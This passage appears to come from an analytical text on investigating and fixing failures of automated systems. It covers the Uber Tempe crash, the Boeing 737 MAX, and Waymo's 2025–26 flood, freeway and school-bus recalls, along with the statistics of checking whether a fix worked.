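Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) starts from ordinary work rather than from the accident. Functional resonance is his term for ordinary variations that coincide and reinforce one another. According to Patriarca (2020), Hollnagel first described FRAM in 2004 as the Functional Resonance Accident Model. The later name reflects the Safety-II view that success and failure have the same source.

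Hollnagel (2017) sets out the main steps in *FRAM*. The analyst first identifies the essential functions of the activity, the things that have to be done, and describes each by up to six aspects: its input, output, preconditions, resources, control and timing. For the function "watch the road", the input is the scene ahead, the output is a decision to take over or not, and attention is a resource. Next, the analyst describes how each function normally varies and how far it could vary. The analyst then examines particular runs of the activity, called instantiations, to see how variations in one function affect the others. Finally, the analyst proposes ways to monitor and dampen the harmful variations.

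Hardly any of the variations at Tempe were new. About 23 minutes before the crash, the operator had looked down for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road without incident. Operators often met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks. On 18 March, the operator took a long glance down while Herzberg was crossing and the system kept changing its classification of her. Police calculated that she would have been clear of the car if she had walked another 2.1 feet.

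A FRAM analyst would therefore want to know how long operators normally looked away, how this changed over a shift, and how often the software reclassified an object. The recommendations might include shorter monitoring periods and an early warning when long glances away become more common across the team. This data is hard to get. Uber kept records of its video checks only when they revealed a violation, so it had no record of normal behaviour to compare with the crash. FRAM is probably more useful to a company with a running fleet and good logs than to an outsider who arrives after an accident.

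### Macrae's five domains of risk

Macrae, whose work on rehearsing medical failures came up earlier, wanted a framework that would apply to autonomous systems in general. Macrae (2022), in *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, analysed 48 public reports on the Tempe crash. Eighteen came from the federal investigation, seven from Uber or its reviewers and 23 from the press. Macrae labelled every relevant factor in each report, merged the labels into broader concepts and compared the result with existing theories of accidents. This produced five domains, whose initials spell SOTEC:

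- **Structural** risks come from how the parts of a system depend on each other. At Tempe, a wrong classification led to a wrong prediction, which left too little time to brake.
- **Organisational** risks come from how people manage and supervise the work, for example the removal of the second operator.
- **Technological** risks come from what the machine can and cannot do, such as the loss of path history.
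- **Epistemic** risks come from how people build up knowledge of a system, and from what they remain ignorant of.
- **Cultural** risks come from shared values, beliefs and habits.

The framework is a useful check on an investigation that has found only technical faults, but its domains overlap. The one-second delay appears under three of them because it let a small disturbance grow, left the operator uninformed, and made the ride smoother but less safe. Counting the entries in each domain would not show which kind of risk mattered most.

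Macrae calls the framework "necessarily provisional", partly because it rests on a single case. One crash can show that a combination of conditions is dangerous, but not how common it is or how much each condition raised the risk. Finding that out would require comparing Uber with developers that had the same weaknesses but no fatal crash. A single case also can't show that the five domains are complete. The framework also depends on its sources, almost half of which were press reports, some of them contested.

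### Did the blame fall on the right person?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with the Tempe crash. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of an impact to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure, which protects the technology and the people behind it. One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early news coverage blamed the operators, although their instruments had given them misleading information about the cooling water.

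Appicharla (2025), in *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, similarly argues that experts overestimated the role of operator error at Tempe and underestimated that of the driving system. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but they charged the operator the following year. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

The comparison with Three Mile Island is inexact. The plant's operators were trying to do their job with bad information, while the operator in Tempe had a clear view of the road and was watching television, which contributed to the crash. But the NTSB itself wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures, and that they get worse at it as failures become rarer. Uber made this unreliable safeguard its last line of defence and then weakened it. If the purpose of an investigation is to prevent the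 next crash, the probable cause should begin with that decision. The agency says it does not assign blame, but readers can easily take a probable cause that begins with one employee's phone use as blaming her.

### Hindsight and "but for" reasoning

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how well they could have predicted it. Appicharla (2024), in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, distinguishes this hindsight bias from outcome bias, the habit of judging a decision by its result. Bruce Landsberg, vice chairman of the National Transportation Safety Board, wrote that the Tempe crash was predictable except for its exact time and place. It may not have seemed predictable at Uber, whose cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. The company had recorded 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over 18 months, none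 of which involved a car hitting a person.

Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by relying on evidence from before the accident. Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, so it knew about this hazard when it designed software that did not account for it. It also knew that some operators used their phones. Criticism of Uber on both points therefore does not depend on hindsight. It is less certain that anyone should have foreseen the effect of the new tablet, which did make one of the two jobs easier.

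The usual test of a cause is whether the accident would have happened without it, but too many factors pass this test for it to show which are worth changing. Herzberg would probably have lived if she had crossed a minute later, if the operator had not been distracted by a phone, or if the Volvo's automatic emergency braking had not been disabled.

Testing factors one at a time can lead an investigator to dismiss those that matter in combination. When the software in Uber's car recognised the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. If it had braked at once, without the one-second delay, even though braking could only soften the collision, a rough calculation suggests that it would still have hit Herzberg at about 33 mph instead of 39, because its braking built up at no more than 5 m/s³. If Uber had kept the delay but allowed braking to build up at 20 m/s³, as it did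 after the crash, the speed would hardly have changed, because only 0.2 seconds were left. With both changes, the estimated impact speed falls to about 22 mph, at which a pedestrian is much more likely to survive.

### When the behaviour was learned from data

The federal investigators best explained the faults that lay in rules people had written. An engineer can find the instruction that discarded Herzberg's past positions and change it. It is much less clear why the software kept changing its classification of her. One passage of the NTSB report attributes the failure to recognise her as a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. Another says that the software could identify pedestrians away from crosswalks but did not expect them to cross there, and that identifying objects is hard for any automated driving system. Appicharla complains that the agency neither examined the machine-learning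 algorithms behind the wrong classifications nor asked Uber whether the training data had gaps.

Even with full access, the answer might have been unsatisfying. A trained classifier stores what it has learned in a very large number of numerical weights, and usually no single weight is wrong in the way that a line of code can be. Ryan Conmy and colleagues note that it can be hard to determine which element of the training led to a failure. They give the example of a car that misses a stop sign partly because people mislabelled images in a database of over 100,000. The curators did not intend the database for safety-critical use, and the engineers could not have checked every image by hand. The bad labels are a cause, but the people who made them probably do not deserve blame, though the engineers who chose the database may deserve more.

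If investigators have preserved the exact software and sensor data, they can still replay the scene and change one thing at a time, for instance by removing the bicycle or brightening the light. They can also search the training data for people pushing bicycles at night, and retrain the classifier with more such examples, though retraining may change its behaviour in other situations. These experiments usually show what makes an error more likely, for example that the classifier makes this mistake more often when a bicycle hides part of a person's body. They do not prove that a gap in the training data caused one particular error.

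Engineers may be able to prevent another crash without explaining every error that led to the first. After the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, Uber changed its software to keep an object's past positions even when the object's classification changed. This fix works whether or not anyone can explain the wrong classifications. Engineers could make it because a separate part of the software predicted objects' paths, using rules they could read. In newer systems where one neural network turns sensor data directly into a planned path for the car, an investigator may find no such part to inspect or repair. The remaining options are to retrain the network, add an independent check such as separate emergency braking, or restrict where the car may drive.

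## Restricting operation and redesigning the system after a failure

Within hours of a serious failure, a company has to decide whether its other vehicles may keep running while engineers look for the cause. Later it has to decide what to change permanently. Retraining a network or adding a separate braking system takes at least weeks.

Managers can restrict operation before they know the cause of a failure, if the restriction covers every plausible cause. If robotaxis have driven into closed freeway lanes, taking them off freeways prevents more of these incidents whether the fault is in the cameras, the map or the planning software. An interim remedy is a temporary restriction or patch that a company uses until the permanent remedy is ready. A narrow interim remedy costs less than a wide one but relies more on a correct diagnosis. The weakest kind is to leave the machine unchanged and warn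 the people around it to be ready.

### Flying on after a crash: the Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose to issue a warning after a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft had an automatic function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). The MAX's engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, so the nose tended to rise when the wings already met the air at a steep angle. MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. MCAS read the angle from only one of the aircraft's two sensors, and on the Lion Air flight that sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots brought it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed again, in a cycle that repeated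 more than 20 times.

On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to remind crews of an existing procedure for switching off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. Boeing began to rewrite the software while the aircraft stayed in service.

In December 2018, FAA staff estimated that leaving MCAS unchanged would lead to about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to the US House transportation committee's final report of September 2020. The estimate assumed that 99 out of 100 crews would handle the fault correctly.

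A rough calculation shows how an official could read that estimate and still let the aircraft fly. The FAA assumed an eventual fleet of about 4,800. If each aircraft flies for 25 years, 15 crashes is a rate of one per 8,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were in service, so the expected number of crashes during a six-month wait for new software was about 0.025, or a chance of one in 40. Even that seems too high when a crash kills well over a hundred people. The figure also depends heavily on the assumption that only one crew in 100 would fail to cope. If half of them failed, the expected number of crashes would be 1.25.

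On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. A sensor had again given a false reading. The crew had switched off the stabiliser motor as the procedure required, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after most other regulators had done so.

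An interim remedy should not depend on the safeguard that has just failed. In September 2019, the NTSB reported that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unwanted MCAS activation without the other alarms that a failed sensor also sets off. The design therefore relied on quick and correct action by pilots, and so did the interim remedy.

The MAX stayed on the ground in the United States for 20 months. The redesigned software compares the readings from both sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS can act only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and it can no longer overpower the pilots' control column. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid when it sold the aircraft.

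### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road in San Antonio with a 40 mph speed limit. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that the car detected water it might not be able to cross and continued at reduced speed. The flood swept it into Salado Creek. Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in the city about two weeks earlier, according to a local news story quoted in Off the Kuff's *Waymo to resume service in San Antonio after two flooding incidents*. Waymo's chronology in the recall report begins on 20 April, so it is unclear what the company learned from the earlier incident.

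The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. All 3,791 affected cars had these limits by that night. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall. Waymo also stopped service in San Antonio but kept the rest of the fleet running.

These limits worked only if Waymo could predict where water would collect. In early May, a Waymo stalled in water on an Austin road while human drivers passed in the next lane, according to Traffic Technology Today. On 20 May, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during rush hour, and an empty Waymo became trapped. Waymo said this happened before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*.

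The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes a video journalist's ride in another Waymo that afternoon. Her 20-minute commute took two and a half hours. The car first pulled over for safety into a flooded church car park, and a remote agent had to reverse it out. It then entered a flooded street at normal speed. Under a bridge, it took the lane with deeper water and got stuck a third time. The newspaper asked Waymo how its cars would respond to flooding from a burst water main, which no weather service would predict, but the company did not answer.

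At least two of the journalist's three stops do not match the defect Waymo described in the recall filing, in which a car detects deep water on a faster road and slows without stopping. Limits on faster roads would not keep a car out of a flooded car park. A car that enters water at normal speed has probably failed to detect it, in which case making cars brake harder for detected water would not help.

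Waymo then widened the restriction, and by late May it had paused service in Atlanta, Nashville, Houston, Dallas and Austin as well as San Antonio, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). Service resumed in Atlanta before the end of the month, but not in San Antonio until September. By then Waymo had sped up its weather alerts and updated the software to detect floodwater better and route around it, as CultureMap San Antonio's *Waymo reboots San Antonio robotaxis after April flooding incident* (2026) reported. NHTSA (2026) had told the company to file an amended report once it could describe the permanent remedy. The September changes may be that remedy, although Waymo described them only in general terms.

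They did not end the problem. On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance, but one car still blocked a flooded junction and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026), an entry in a registry of AI incidents. Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m.

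### Freeway construction zones

The second recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 incidents. In six of them, on 11 and 19 April, cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and entered planned construction zones. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began meeting on 20 April, the day of the San Antonio flood, and restricted freeway driving until the company had improved how its cars learned of closures and responded to them.

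Freeway driving then resumed, and on 18 May seven cars entered lanes under construction in the Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of it. A better list of planned closures would not necessarily have prevented either failure. A passenger in a May incident told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and that police chased it (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

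This time Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways until it could identify and address the root causes. It recalled 3,871 driving systems, and on 16 June it began installing new software that recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also enabled remote assistants to do more to help a car that has entered a zone. It began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, four days before the last car received the update. Public freeway rides resumed from 30 July, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

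The incidents started again in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reported in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets the same day. The company filed a new recall on 19 November, covering 4,488 vehicles, and is still working on the remedy. None of the incidents in either recall caused a collision or an injury.

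### Comparing the two recalls

| | Flooded roads | Construction zones |
|---|---|---|
| Driving systems recalled | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Defect in the filing | Slows but may not stop for deep water on faster roads | Enters closed freeway lanes and drives at speed |
| Main interim remedy | Avoid times and places with a raised flood risk | No driverless freeway driving |
| While it was in force | More cars entered floodwater | The cars could not enter a freeway closure |
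| Later changes | Faster weather alerts and better flood detection | Better recognition, new priorities, lower speed, more remote help |
| After those changes | Two cars stopped in flooded San Francisco streets | 11 incidents, a state ban and a new recall |

Withdrawing from freeways was the better interim remedy because a car can use its map to avoid them, but the map does not show whether a drain has just blocked. Waymo could also keep its taxis running on ordinary streets. To avoid floods with the same certainty, it would have had to stop service whenever heavy rain was possible, which is often in a wet Atlanta spring. However, avoiding freeways makes trips slower and may take the cars past more pedestrians and cyclists.

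The success of a restriction is little evidence of how well the permanent remedy will work. While the cars were off the freeways, Waymo could test its new software only in simulation, on test tracks or with a specialist behind the wheel. There were 13 incidents in the 38 days up to 18 May and 11 in the 40 days up to 9 November. Outsiders can't tell from these similar counts whether the software improved, because the cars may have met many more closures in the autumn. Waymo had expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego in August, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). To judge the software, outsiders would need Waymo to publish how many closures the cars passed correctly.

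The information the company did publish is enough to criticise the April decision. The company restored freeway driving after improving its handling of closures it knew about in advance, and within a month seven cars drove into lanes that road crews had marked with cones. It should have lifted the restriction only once the cars could recognise closures it didn't know about in advance.

### What to change for good

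Permanent changes differ in how much of the system they reach. The table runs from the narrowest to the widest.

| Change | What it can cure | What it cannot cure |
|---|---|---|
| Map or weather restriction | Exposure to a danger whose place or time someone can predict | Dangers that arrive without warning |
| Added rule | A wrong response to a situation the software recognises | Situations it fails to recognise |
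| Retraining | Poor recognition or judgement across many similar scenes | Information the sensors never captured |
| New sensors or architecture | Blind spots and reliance on a single component | Bad decisions about where and when to operate |
| New staffing or management | Weak supervision, rushed expansion, ignored warnings | Faults that develop faster than people can act |

Restricting a car's operation after a failure does not make the car more capable. If a robotaxi has driven over a fire hose, for example, its operator can keep the fleet away from streets where the fire department reports a fire. But a taxi that reaches the fire before the report arrives could still drive over a hose.

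Rules are quick to write and easy to inspect, but a new rule can create new problems. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision that led to one of Waymo's November recalls. A car obeyed a police officer's directions, and then something blocked its view of the officer. An engineer might add a rule that a car must follow an officer's last signal until it sees another, but a car told to stop could then wait indefinitely after the officer has left. A new rule can also conflict with older ones, so the software needs to rank them. In the Bay Area, the ranking may have sent cars between the cones.

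Retraining suits failures that no short rule can describe, such as mistaking a deep flood for a shallow puddle. It works only if the sensor data differs between the two cases. A camera records the surface of brown water but not the missing road beneath it, and more training examples won't change that. Either the operator then needs another source of information, such as a depth sensor or a survey of low points in the road, or the car has to treat every such surface as impassable.

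Architectural changes address more failures because they can work whatever the cause, as the wheel-slip check that stopped the Cruise car did. The redesigned 737 MAX can handle a disagreement between its two sensors without identifying the cause. But new hardware takes time to build and certify, and an extra component can fail or interfere with others, as Volvo's emergency braking did with Uber's radar.

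Staffing and management changes have the broadest effects, since managers decide how fast a fleet grows and what evidence is needed to lift a restriction. They are also the easiest changes to announce without improving anything. A new safety officer who cannot stop operations changes little. A better safety department also would not have kept the Cruise car still during the three seconds its remote assistants were connecting. After most serious failures, a company needs to change both the machine and the way people supervise it.

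### When a fix breaks something that worked

A regression is a failure introduced by a change meant to improve the system. In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed within minutes of each other during tests in light rain at Pendleton, Oregon. According to NTSB documents that Bloomberg reported on in May 2025, a software update had made the drones' lidar more prone to false readings in rain. The software on both drones registered a landing and cut the motors about 200 feet above the ground. The previous model had switches that physically detected contact with the ground, which Amazon left off the MK30. Amazon disputed that the switches would have prevented the crashes, but a switch that required ground contact before the motors stopped seems likely to have made a difference.

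Engineers could trace the drones' fault to a particular update and read what it changed. They can't read the effects of retraining a neural network in the same way, because retraining can change any of the network's weights, and the same weights affect many behaviours. If most of the new examples show fire hoses, nothing in the process stops the network from getting worse at recognising cyclists. Researchers call an extreme loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

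Even a slight loss of performance elsewhere can outweigh the gain from retraining, because the failure that prompted the retraining is usually rare. Suppose a fleet meets ten hoses a month and mishandles four. After retraining, it mishandles one in 20, which prevents about 3.5 failures a month. But the fleet also meets 10,000 cyclists a month in low sun, and its error rate with them rises from 0.01% to 0.1%, which adds nine failures a month. An engineer who tests the new software on 1,000 such cyclists has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing no errors.

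The most common protection is to mix old examples with the new ones, so that training penalises errors on both. This protects performance only on the kinds of cases that engineers think to include. In 2017, Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind proposed another method, which estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and makes the important weights harder to change. In *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021), Yan and colleagues measured "negative flips", cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. They found that a new model can have many negative flips even when its average accuracy is better, and they reduced the number by training the new model to imitate the old one on cases the old one got right.

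The way a model learns the new skill also affects how much it forgets. *RL's Razor* (2025), by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, compared supervised training, in which a model copies examples, with reinforcement learning, in which it practises and receives rewards. When both methods reached the same skill on a new task, the model trained by reinforcement learning had forgotten less. The researchers' explanation is that a model learning from its own attempts tends to settle on a solution close to what it already does. The further a model's behaviour on the new task moved from the original, the more it forgot. They tested language models and a model that controls a robot arm, so the result suggests a method for driving software but does not show that it works there.

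Operators also limit the damage from regressions that get through. They can run new software in the background while the old version drives the car, and compare the two versions' decisions. They can install it on a few cars first, which works only if those cars meet enough of the rare situations to reveal a problem. They can also go back to the previous version, but this brings back the fault that the update was supposed to fix. If that fault was dangerous, operators have to reinstate the interim restriction too.

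### Fixing the instance or questioning the assumption

*Organizational Learning*, a 1978 book by the organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, distinguished two ways of responding to an error. In single-loop learning, people correct the error and keep the goals and assumptions behind their actions. In double-loop learning, they also question those goals and assumptions. Argyris compared single-loop learning to a thermostat that turns on the heat whenever a room falls below 68 degrees. In his analogy, double-loop learning would also involve asking whether 68 was the right setting.

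After the Lion Air crash, reminding pilots of a procedure was single-loop learning. It relied on the assumption that crews would diagnose the fault in seconds amid several alarms, which Boeing and the FAA did not properly question until after the second crash. Waymo's faster weather alerts likewise correct the timing of a warning without changing the assumption that warnings will come before the water. The newspaper directly challenged that assumption when it asked about a burst water main.

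Double-loop learning is slow, and most faults need only a fix. A company that questioned every assumption after every incident would never finish a repair. Engineers have good reason to question their assumptions when a failure recurs in a different form after a repair that worked as intended. Waymo's cars passed ramp signs in April, drove between cones in May and entered closed lanes again in the autumn. Each time, engineers could improve how the cars recognise a closure, but this would keep the assumption that a car may use a freeway unless it detects a reason not to. Waymo could instead let a car join a freeway only when road authorities have confirmed which lanes are open, or when another vehicle has just driven the route. It would then lose many trips, especially at night, when much of the construction takes place.

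## Checking whether a fix worked

Installing an update does not prove that it works. All of Waymo's cars had new construction-zone software by the end of June 2026, and by October some were driving into closed freeway lanes again. Fixes for rare failures are especially hard to check, because several weeks can pass without a failure even if the update did nothing.

During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had their red lights flashing and stop signs extended, both before and after an update meant to prevent this. Drivers in the United States must stop for these signals because children may be about to cross the road. Waymo has reported no collisions in these incidents.

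### How an update made stopped cars drive on

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to an older feature that stopped working properly after a change elsewhere in the software. The feature was designed to keep Waymo's cars from holding up priority vehicles, including city buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software with a different method of predicting what other road users intend to do, and the release spread through the fleet in mid-September. The software could now classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the road while the stop arm was still out.

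The August release therefore caused a kind of regression that is easy to miss. An engineer testing each part separately might have found the new predictions better on average and would have found the older feature unchanged. Only a test of the complete system with a stopped school bus in front of it could have revealed the fault.

Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo came out of a side street, stopped for a school bus, then drove around the front of it near students getting off. A news report about the Atlanta incident led the federal regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably had similar incidents before.

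Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while analysing a rise in such events. On 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside the normal schedule.

### Testing a fix before release

Engineers should start by replaying the recorded sensor data through the old software to confirm that it drives on as it did in the street, and then run the new software on the same data. If the old version waits for the bus in the replay, the replay has not recreated the conditions of the failure, and a pass by the new version doesn't show that the fix worked. The recording also becomes less useful once the new version behaves differently. The data came from a car that drove off, so a simulator has to fill in what the sensors would have detected if the car had stayed put, including how long the bus waited and what the drivers behind it did.

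A fix can work on the recorded events and fail on slightly different ones, so engineers also need to test variants. The bus might be ahead of the car, on the opposite side of the road or across the end of a side street, and its lights might flash for five seconds or a minute. Other drivers might overtake, or an ambulance might come up behind. Buses from different manufacturers also look different. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December, Austin's school district lent Waymo a car park and seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Waymo described the work as collecting data on light patterns and conditions, which would have been more useful before the hotfix than after it.

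Next, engineers rerun the old tests to look for regressions. The hotfix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over getting out of another vehicle's way. That is the right order, but the car must still make way for an ambulance when no school bus is involved, and it should not wait for an hour behind a parked bus whose stop arm has jammed. Engineers should compare the old and new versions case by case to find any negative flips, which are cases the old version handled correctly and the new one does not. Changing one thing at a time also helps. Waymo's release included other changes to how the cars behave around school buses, which made it harder to tell what each change achieved.

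After these tests, the company releases the fix in stages, starting with a few cars. Waymo says it validated the hotfix, then installed it on its cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The recall report does not describe the tests or the results that would have stopped the rollout.

Managers should set that threshold before the release, along with what they will do if the update misses it. If they wait for the results, they can describe almost anything as progress. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reported that Waymo told a Texas television station the update had "meaningfully improved performance", but a claim like that doesn't specify what result would count as failure. A better criterion would be that no updated car passes a bus with its stop arm out during a stated number of encounters. It should cover passes from any cause, not only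 the fault that engineers have found, because a child crossing the road is in the same danger whatever made the car move.

After the release, the company has to keep watching the fleet. Its own recordings are much better for this than police citations, because it can search its logs for every car that moved while a stop arm was out. A citation requires a camera on the bus and an officer who reviews the video.

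### The rollout and the later violations

On 5 November, the day the rollout began, Waymo wrote to the Austin school district that updates were in place to resolve the issue. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers dated 20 November, disputed this. It counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop running its cars from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

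The district concluded too early from the five violations that the updates were not working. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 videos to between 19 August and 14 November, three days before the rollout ended, so some or all of the five cars may still have had the old software. Waymo had made this misunderstanding more likely by announcing the updates on the first day of a twelve-day rollout. To tell whether the updates worked, an investigator needs to know which software each car was running at the time of its violation. NHTSA requested this information on 3 December in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025).

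On 1 December, two weeks after the last car received the update, a Waymo in Austin passed a school bus that was loading students and had been flashing its red lights for nearly a minute. The school district's police chief took this as proof that the changes had not resolved the problem, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*.

NHTSA was also pressing for a recall. The head of its defects office emailed Waymo on 24 November to ask whether it would file one (Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025)). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to file, and the company submitted the recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 driving systems. Every car already had the remedy, so the filing did not change how the cars drove. Waymo also refused to suspend service during school hours because it considered its fixes sufficient (Axios' *Waymo agrees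 to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025)).

FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* reports more violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the district's total to 24. The 13 December date may be wrong, because it was a Saturday. Federal investigators also list an incident on 14 January with a bus on a special-needs route. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports one more on 25 March.

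### The wrong answer of 12 January

The NTSB opened its own investigation on 23 January. Its preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on a road with two lanes in each direction. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were extended. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

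The Waymo sent a query to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. Another car drove past. The assistant answered "No", and the Waymo passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, the Waymo and five ordinary passenger cars.

On this account, the Waymo stopped, sent a question to a remote assistant and passed the bus because the answer was wrong, not because its software classified it as being in the way. The car would have passed the bus even if the hotfix worked as intended. Testing the software without the remote assistants could not have revealed this problem. It is also unclear whether the November changes made the cars send such questions more often, which would have replaced some software errors with human ones.

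One remedy would be to make the car stay stopped when its cameras show an extended stop arm, regardless of what a single remote assistant answers. In December, almost six weeks before this incident, NHTSA had asked Waymo to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses.

The NTSB has published only preliminary findings so far and has not stated a probable cause. It expected the investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so the final report may appear in early 2027.

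### How many clean weeks are enough

Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault it had found. They date from 25 September to 14 November, a period of about 7.3 weeks, so the rate was

12 ÷ 7.3 ≈ 1.65 citations a week.

If citations occur independently at an average rate of *r* a week, they follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of seeing none in *t* weeks is

P(none) = e^(−*r* × *t*).

If the update did nothing, the chance of two clean weeks is e^(−1.65 × 2) = e^(−3.3), or about 4%. The table gives the chance of clean runs of different lengths, depending on how far the true rate fell.

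| Clean weeks | Rate unchanged | Half the old rate | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19% | 44% | 66% | 85% |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 44% | 72% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 4% | 19% | 52% |
| 7.3 | Under 0.01% | 0.2% | 5% | 30% |

Two weeks without a violation are fairly good evidence that an update had some effect, but weak evidence that it reduced violations enough. A fix that left a quarter of the violations in place would still produce two clean weeks 44% of the time. Ruling out a quarter of the old rate with 95% confidence requires a clean run long enough that it would have only a 5% chance of happening at that rate. Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, this takes 3 ÷ (0.25 × 1.65 violations per week), or about seven weeks. Ruling out a tenth of the old rate takes 18 weeks, around half a school year.

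The formula also shows that a staged release reveals little about a rare failure. If a tenth of the fleet runs an ineffective update for a week, the expected number of citations for those cars is 0.165, and there is an 85% chance of seeing none. A staged release can catch common new faults, such as cars braking for no reason, but it cannot confirm that cars have stopped passing school buses unless the company can also count more frequent warning signs, such as cars starting to creep forward while a stop arm is out.

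If a violation occurs after a fix, engineers should find out whether the old fault caused it. A single violation does not prove that the fix is worthless. Even with a fix that removes 95% of violations, there is a 45% chance of at least one in 7.3 weeks.

These figures are imprecise. A true rate from about 0.85 to 2.9 a week could plausibly have produced 12 citations in that time, and at 0.85 the chance of two weeks without a citation after an update that fixed nothing rises to 18%. The 7.3 weeks also begin and end with a citation, which inflates the estimated rate. Counting from mid-September, when the faulty release spread, to the end of the rollout gives about nine weeks and 1.3 citations a week. Ruling out a quarter of that rate would take nine weeks without a citation instead of seven.

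### Correcting for school holidays and fleet growth

A car can pass a stopped school bus only when school buses are running. No violation in Austin is known between the end of the rollout on 17 November and 1 December, but those two weeks included Thanksgiving, on 27 November. If the district closed for that whole week, only four school days were left. The chance of seeing no violations even if the update did nothing was then 27%, rather than the 4% expected over two full school weeks. A test of 7.3 school weeks starting on 18 November would have lasted until about the end of January, allowing for two weeks of winter holidays, while a test of 7.3 calendar weeks would have ended on 8 January.

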